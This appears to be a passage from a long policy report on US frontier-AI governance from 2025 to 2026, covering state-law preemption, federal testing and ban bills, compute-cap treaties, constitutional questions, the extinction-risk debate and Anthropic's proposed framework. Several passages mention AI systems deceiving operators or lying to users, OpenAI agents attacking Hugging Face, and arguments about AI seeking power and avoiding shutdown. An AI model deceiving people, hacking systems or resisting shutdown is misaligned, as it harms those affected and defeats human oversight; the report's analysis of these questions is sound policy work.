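In November House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump, who had made no direct public statement on the summer's moratorium, this time called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, thought Trump's endorsement might bring earlier Republican critics into line. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas still spoke against the new attempt.

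David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the final push to block state AI laws. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reported that negotiators discussed exempting state laws on children's safety and on transparency. The transparency exemption might have preserved SB 53, California's new frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom had signed in September. The California Attorney General's Office still wrote to oppose the provision, citing SB 53 among its reasons.

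Members of the defence committees resisted putting preemption of state AI laws in the defence bill. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and the text that lawmakers published on 7 December left it out.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that preemption without a real federal standard was "dead in the water". It noted that by the end of the fight, Nathan Leamer, who ran a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had endorsed a framework that his side would have considered too expansive six months earlier. The prediction has held up so far. The next large proposal from House members, published in June 2026, paired three years of preemption with safety plans and incident reports for large frontier developers, according to Axios' *What's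 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The December order

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives several agencies a part in challenging state laws until Congress provides one:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws in court.
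- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

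Under the order, Trump's advisers would also draft a preemption law for Congress. Their proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but the order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 by name, according to Duball. The final text names only Colorado, for its law against discrimination by algorithms.

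The FCC's standard looked like the most direct threat to frontier laws, since SB 53 mostly requires reporting and disclosure. Tech Policy Press argued that the FCC has no power to impose such a standard, because its authority covers communications providers and not AI companies. The rest of the order had little immediate effect. The order does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring (2025) noted, and a state law stays in effect until a court blocks it.

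The task force began work in January 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against the Colorado law, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety framework. The Commerce Department's list, due on 11 March, had not appeared when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described the case.

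New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026. By June states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). The order may still have discouraged some legislators, but a count of new bills would not show this.

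### When Congress has overridden the states before

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that, for earlier technologies, Congress usually preempted state rules after they had begun to conflict but before they were entrenched. It usually set a federal rule in their place.

Car emissions are the closest parallel. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers argued that California's smog made it a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits, the industry started asking for a national standard. Congress authorised federal rules in 1965 and overrode the states in 1967, except for California, which could seek a waiver. Food manufacturers facing many state labelling bills in the late 1980s also lobbied for one national rule, and Congress gave them a strict one that states could enforce but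 not change.

In other cases, accidents or the need for expertise mattered more. Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 after military and civilian aircraft, flying under separate rules, collided. It built up national regulators for medicines and nuclear power partly because few states could have employed enough scientists.

The moratorium's supporters could point to one precedent in which a single state's law prompted Congress to act. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal labeling law that overrode it. But even in that case, Congress replaced the state's rule with a federal one. About half the states were also considering labels of their own, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. There is no comparable agreement that frontier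 AI is safe.

The pattern may also have a constitutional reason. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court as holding that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must create a federal scheme that regulates private parties. A moratorium without such a scheme could have been challenged on this ground.

By these standards, the case for overriding state AI laws was weak in 2025. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, and many dealt with sexual deepfakes or political advertising. Only Colorado had put extensive duties on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins still thought federal rules made the most sense for frontier models, because companies sell the same model nationwide and the federal government has the security expertise. They also warned the industry that a single national regulator can be slower and stricter than the states, as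 critics say the federal drug and nuclear power agencies are.

This history helps explain why preemption of state laws became the concession required for a federal safety standard. Companies that wanted relief from state laws needed Democratic votes, and congressional Democrats would not consider preemption outside a negotiated, bipartisan law. People who wanted a federal standard needed Republican votes and, preferably, little opposition from industry, and they could offer preemption in return. Such a deal is hard to reach because a weak federal standard that cancels stronger state laws would leave safety advocates worse off than no deal, while a strict one might be worse for companies than the state laws they already face.

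### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Josh Hawley, who had helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium, introduced a federal safety bill with Richard Blumenthal on 29 September 2025. The bill did not preempt state laws, so it offered companies nothing in return for the duties it would impose on them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers of these systems would have to take part from the time they prepared a training run. On request, they would hand over code, training data and weights. Government testers would try to break each system's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers, partly in classified tests. They would also estimate how likely the system was to escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy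 build weapons. The developer would receive a report on the risks.

Nobody could release a system, including as open source, unless its developer was complying, and each day of violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million. The bill sets no minimum standard for systems to meet, although news coverage described the programme as federal approval for advanced AI. A developer that joined and supplied what the department asked for could release a system even if it had performed badly. The bill therefore resembles compulsory inspection more than licensing, though the inspectors would see far more than any state official does.

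The inspection was meant to lead to stricter, permanent oversight. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for this, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware. The department would also assess whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity" and propose ways to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

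One weakness is the definition of loss of control, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Chatbots do this daily in harmless ways, so the department would have had to decide which failures mattered before its statistics could be very useful.

LegisLetter lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. That same month, he had published a framework that revived the moratorium and proposed letting AI companies seek relief from federal rules. A poor reception is unsurprising given his views, but most bills stop at this stage regardless of who chairs the committee.

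### How often AI bills die

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tried to measure the problem in *From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. They collected 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025 and calculated an action rate:

action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

Researchers reported a rate of 4.23 percent and concluded that the United States has proposals but lacks legislative action. Of the 150 bills, 89 had stalled in committee, and the three that had passed were not about AI safety.

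The 4.23 percent figure does not match the study's own chart, which shows three bills passed and one declined. That is four out of 150, or 2.7 percent. The figure may come from a different version of the dataset, since six out of 142 would give 4.23 percent. The measure is also an odd guide to success because it counts a bill that Congress votes down the same as one that becomes law.

AI bills fail about as often as bills in general. Khan and colleagues put the share of all bills that reach an outcome at 6.25 percent. At that rate, about nine of the 150 AI bills would have reached one, but their figures imply that only four or six did. A shortfall of three could easily be chance, and a shortfall of five would be only somewhat unusual. The comparison is also unfair to bills introduced in 2025, which had until January 2027 to pass. For enactment alone, *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent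 LLMs* (2026) uses a historical American rate of 14 bills in 558, or 2.5 percent. The rate for AI bills was 2 percent if all three that passed became law.

Khan and colleagues also used a regression to test whether any of twelve factors, including a bill's subject, chamber and bipartisan support, predicted stalling. Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027), and they concluded that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall.

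This result is weak. If none of the twelve factors mattered, there would be roughly a 28 percent chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.027 or lower. The usual correction for testing several factors, which the study reports using, requires a p-value below about 0.004. The finding may also depend on what counts as stalling. If that category excluded bills that saw no action, a well-supported bill could look worse merely because it reached a committee.

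A much larger dataset, covering bills from 1973 to 2025, points the other way. In *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026) found that in both chambers a bill's chance of passing rises with its number of sponsors. They do not claim that more sponsors cause a bill to pass, and commemorative measures, which tend to attract many sponsors, may account for some of the pattern. Still, the smaller study is not a good enough reason for anyone drafting an AI bill to turn away supporters. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a 2026 paper that repeats the 4.23 percent figure, lists the difficulty of coordinating many sponsors only as one of the "correlates" of stalling.

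*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a 2026 follow-up by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, examined 1,419 state AI bills. It found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and that support from both parties mattered most for enactment. It also found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. That ratio is unreliable if the federal rate is again based on about three bills, and it combines frontier safety with much easier subjects such as deepfakes. A higher state rate is still plausible, because most state bills do not need a 60-vote majority. The difference may also explain why companies that had lost in Sacramento and Albany turned to Congress, where bills are easy to block, and why they then had difficulty passing preemption there.

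## Bans, treaties and the dispute over the evidence, 2023 to 2026

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have let companies keep building stronger models as long as government inspectors could test them. Other proposals from these years would stop development at a fixed limit. In March 2023, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Later proposals specified where the limit would lie, who would check it and what would happen to anyone who crossed it.

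### A global cap on computing power

In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI proposed three linked measures to the governments attending Britain's AI safety summit that November. ControlAI later asked British MPs to support a ban.

The main proposal was a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold California later adopted. Only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could exceed this cap. Its scientists would work in a closed facility on an isolated network and study how to control very powerful systems. A company planning a model below the cap but above a second limit, the "danger threshold", would first have to convince a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Models below that threshold would face no new rules.

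Governments would also build a "kill switch", meaning a team and a procedure for ordering a company or its cloud provider to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Officials would rehearse every few months, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Miotti objected mainly that companies' voluntary safety policies let development continue until a test finds something dangerous. He wanted developers to prove safety first, as the builders of nuclear reactors must, but he conceded that AI experts did not know how to do that. AI developers have nothing like the decades of records that reactor engineers can use on how often pumps and valves fail. The approval stage between the two thresholds might therefore have worked as a second ban until somebody found a way to prove safety.

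Miotti hoped that one leading country would adopt a compute cap on its own and that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provided a text for the treaty, which also included protection for whistleblowers and a promise to avoid an AI arms race. No government adopted the cap.

### The draft agreement of 2025

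In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement did not explain how a ban would work. The following month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed one approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

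The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same cap as Miotti's, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

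Scher and colleagues propose enforcing the limits mainly by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, come from a few suppliers and are needed by the thousand to train a frontier model. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. Inspectors at data centres would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

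Based on the European Commission's figures for the H100, 16 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. A developer with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to reach the banned scale. Linking several clusters could allow it to reach that scale sooner, which is one reason to restrict research on training a model across scattered sites.

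On its own, a cap on computing power would grow weaker over time, because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same amount. The draft would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines inspections, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Research would be the hardest part to police, because a researcher can have a useful idea without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

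Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the plan would give up America's lead and many benefits of better AI, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. The halt might last decades. They thought the halt had to be international because an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also accepted that there was no political will for an agreement, and described theirs as a long-term goal.

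### Senator Sanders's bills

Bernie Sanders brought a version of this agenda into Congress. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). The draft text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would keep the moratorium in force until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers.

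In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

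The ban may be much broader than its name suggests. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale in 2026 met this test. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, and researchers had already found existing models lying to users. Unless the new department read these clauses narrowly, the permanent ban could cover much of the advanced AI for which the bill otherwise requires a licence.

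Cappelletti (2026) judged in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. The day before the sponsors unveiled it, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach".

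Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said earlier in the year that they could support slowing down if others did too. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would start whether or not any had been reached. If MIRI's six-month estimate was about right, the sponsors would have had little time to negotiate before the United States lost its lead.

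### What the Constitution allows

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy proposed permits for training AI, and a critic called the plan an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that licensing could survive a court challenge if Congress designed it carefully, but that classifying AI research as secret would face a much harder test. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft.

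Much depends on which parts of an AI system count as speech. In the 1990s a federal court protected a researcher's encryption software because he had used it to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher expect courts following that reasoning to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

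If releasing a model did count as speech, a licence would be an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept such restraints when the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows an appeal to a judge and makes the government justify a refusal. The Center for AI Policy's draft had deadlines and appeals, but it let officials weigh an applicant's reputation, the kind of open-ended discretion that courts distrust.

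A safety test aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a weapon, might have to meet a stricter standard, under which the government would need a compelling reason and could not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, and it did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help defend a law against AI that assists with biological weapons, but they warn that some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract.

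Classifying research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a lower court to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

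In 1979, the government could at least show that hydrogen bombs worked. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power in 2025. They thought an outright ban on AI development might also come close to a classic prior restraint, which is a problem for Sanders's bill and for any American law implementing MIRI's limits on research. A treaty would not solve this problem, because the Constitution also restricts the laws Congress may pass to implement one.

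A president could not easily impose licensing alone either. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court used in 2022 to strike down a climate rule, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Even an agency with that permission might move too slowly. Two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days can take up to eight months in total, not counting the time to draft the rule. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from the White House reviews.

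### Whether the risk is too uncertain to legislate on

Judges who ask for proof of immediate harm raise a question that also divides researchers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can reasonably accept.
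2. A probability can be such a reason only if it rests on similar past events, on a well-supported theory, or on forecasters who have proved accurate at similar questions.
3. Estimates of extinction from AI rest on none of these.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on them.

The risk of extinction from AI can't be estimated the way insurers price car accidents, from millions of earlier ones, or the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. There is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence, and no agreed theory of what it would do. Success at predicting elections doesn't show that forecasters can tell a 1 percent chance of extinction from a 10 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that the risk is zero, and they favour policies that would be worth having whether it is large or small.

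The objection is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which relies largely on the claim that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents must have given a lower figure, and the survey cannot show who was right.

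But unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is low, and legislators who ignore all of them must still decide whether to let companies build these systems. The argument is also weak against a duty to report incidents or publish test results, since such duties are much less burdensome than a ban and are useful against smaller dangers too.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the reasoning behind the fear of extinction instead of the numbers. He starts from Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 developers will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that giving the agents safe goals will be much harder than making them look safe. He argues that some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people and that humanity will eventually lose control permanently,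 which would be an existential catastrophe. Supporters often defend the step about seeking power with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will want it.

Thorstad's critique has this form:

1. The argument needs a very strong claim, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power or similar ends so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.
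2. The leading informal defence shows that training can give an AI somewhat wrong goals, but not goals wrong enough to support this claim.
3. The leading mathematical defence shows that keeping options open is useful for most possible goals, but not that the agents people actually train will have dangerous ones.
4. These defences therefore do not establish the claim that the argument needs.

The mathematical defence is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent chooses among four final states, one of which is shutdown. If the states get different rewards at random, shutdown is the best outcome one time in four. With more states, it is the best outcome even less often, so avoiding shutdown is better under most possible goals.

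Thorstad replies that training does not assign goals at random. He values helping an old woman across the street over robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but it does not follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent could, for example, count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then prefer to count sheep forever. If that conclusion is absurd, we cannot learn much about shutdown by counting possible goals either.

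This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad's case against the informal defence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what an AI agent will do during a task. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although such models can easily explain why hacking is wrong. The attack was nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't establish the strong claim, but it does suggest that moral understanding is less of a safeguard than Thorstad implies.

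He also leaves out the danger of people using AI to do harm. He describes California's SB 1047 as a bill aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks, but much of it dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, and the case for those parts does not depend on AI seeking power.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Supporters of early action reply that the only conclusive proof of an extinction risk might be the extinction itself. Mark and Scher note that governments usually respond after a disaster, as the United States did by tightening financial regulation after the 2008 crash. People survived that crash and could learn from it, which might not be possible after losing control of a superintelligent system. Miotti makes the same point against policies that delay action until a test finds a dangerous ability. In a Senate speech after the November 2026 elections, Sanders said the experts' fears might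 be misplaced, but he would "rather be safe than sorry", as quoted by Giella in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

The reply is most persuasive if disaster would come without warning. If smaller accidents come first, legislators can learn from them, and the incidents of July 2026 gave them some evidence of this kind. The reply also doesn't settle how much a society should give up to avoid a risk it cannot measure. Applied without limit, it would justify banning any technology for which someone could describe a fatal outcome.

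The evidence better supports measures that impose little burden now and make it possible to stop AI development later. Miotti asked governments that could not impose a cap immediately to build the institutions for one, and the MIRI draft includes a version that countries could introduce in stages. Someone who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could still support a register of large chip clusters, for instance, because it would also help the government enforce export controls. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence, or much more willingness to act without it.

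### What experts and local officials believed

Lawmakers who look to experts for an answer will find them divided. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers. Some of the results were:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
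| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |

If every respondent rated every statement, at least a fifth agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. These views are compatible, but the overlap is a reason not to read the 77 percent figure as support for strict laws, since researchers can work on a danger without wanting Congress to ban anything.

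Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety research, and suggested that explaining its basic concepts better might help. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The survey's abstract reports that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that at least 37 percent knew a little about it.

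Just a tenth of those contacted responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Even if the 111 respondents were a random sample, the 43 percent figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed larger samples, with 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Across both years, 72 percent supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

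Those officials served counties, towns and townships, and Hatz and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers. The main questions were about issues such as surveillance, jobs and misinformation, not extinction. An official who wants the government to regulate AI may be thinking of data privacy, where 80 percent wanted stricter rules, and may have no interest in a compute cap. More than half also said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

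The second survey ended in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency and more than three years before Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Since then the technology, the companies' lobbying and the president have all changed. A member of Congress may also believe in a risk and still vote against a bill because of its cost, its effect on state laws or the wishes of party leaders. The two surveys therefore cannot show whether Congress failed to act in 2026 because its members doubted the danger. To find out, researchers would have to ask the members, or compare what they said about the risk with how they acted on particular bills.

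## Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law on frontier AI that would regulate them. OpenAI released its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework eight days later, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company now wanted stricter rules than before. Both plans would require outside testing of the most capable models, but only Anthropic's would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market. Neither plan was a bill, though Anthropic published draft legislation in October.

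### Whom Anthropic's framework would cover

The framework uses a two-part test:

covered = (C > 10^25 FLOP) and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

C is the compute used to train the developer's models, R is its yearly revenue from AI, and S is its yearly spending on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU's. Three invented developers show how the test works:

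| Developer | Largest training run | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered by the framework | Covered if the threshold were 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | $900 million | Yes | No |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 million | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $80 million | $200 million | No | No |

Alder sells popular models that it trains efficiently, so a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not cover it. Birch sells almost nothing, but its spending brings it under the rules. California would not impose its full duties on Birch, because the financial test in its law is based only on revenue. Cedar's model is nearly as large as Alder's, but Cedar is too small a company to be covered, even if it publishes the model's weights for anyone to copy. A drug company that trained a virus-design model with 10^24 FLOP would also not be covered, however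 much money it had. Governor Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for a similar gap.

Like Alder, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply there pointed out that the largest Claude models might still exceed 10^26 FLOP.

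California's law requires model reports only for models above its threshold of 10^26, so it may not cover most of the Claude models of 2026. CSIS estimated in May that lowering the threshold to 10^25 would raise the number of models above it from three to about eighteen. That count relies on outside estimates, which Anthropic says have been too high for its own models. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in Epoch AI's database, but the database has no figure for about half of the models it lists as notable. The threshold may therefore miss a developer that uses less computing to get results similar to those of developers above it.

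Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect his company more than most others because he believes it trains models more efficiently, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

thezvi, in *AI #173*, feared that people would see 10^25 and panic, without noticing that the money test exempts small companies. He preferred either 10^26 or no compute threshold at all. Kaplan's disclosure is a good argument against the first option. The second would cover companies that spend heavily on AI without training any frontier models, such as a large carmaker.

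Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Capability is hard to measure with a single number. Kaplan considered basing limits that AI companies might adopt on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

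### Reports, evaluators and security

The framework names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development, in which AI systems do research that could worsen the other three. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's 2025 transparency plan covered. thezvi thought the four were well chosen but wanted a catch-all category for unforeseen dangers.

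Developers would test their models for each risk and publish a safety framework, as several state laws already require. They would publish a system card for any new model that was materially more capable in one of the four areas, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Every six months they would publish a risk report covering all the models they offered to customers and any substantially riskier ones they used internally. The report would estimate how much risk remained after the company's precautions. Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but an outsider should still be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with full access.

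Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The framework also omits the states' 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, so the framework might not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face the following month.

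Independent evaluation is the larger change from state law. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's estimate of any risk and whether the redactions were justified. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, check only whether a company has followed its own plan.

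A company might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a government body could eventually do the evaluations itself. It concedes that a mature supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. The framework's exemption for trade secrets would allow similar redactions, so outsiders might often have to trust the evaluator instead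 of checking its reasoning, which makes the evaluator's independence especially important.

Developers would also have to protect their models and training systems against outside attackers and their own staff. They would regularly hire or assign people to try to break in, then tell the government what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. They would have to watch for outsiders using distillation to copy their models.

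The framework would ban false or misleading statements and let the government seek fines from developers that failed to test their models, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic gives no figures. The framework would also protect both employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting dangers. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to limit this protection to direct employees.

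### The power to block a model

Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offers options instead of a single design. An agency would review the reports and evaluations, and could act if:

- a developer had not completed or published the required documents
- its evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
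- the developer or the evaluator had found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

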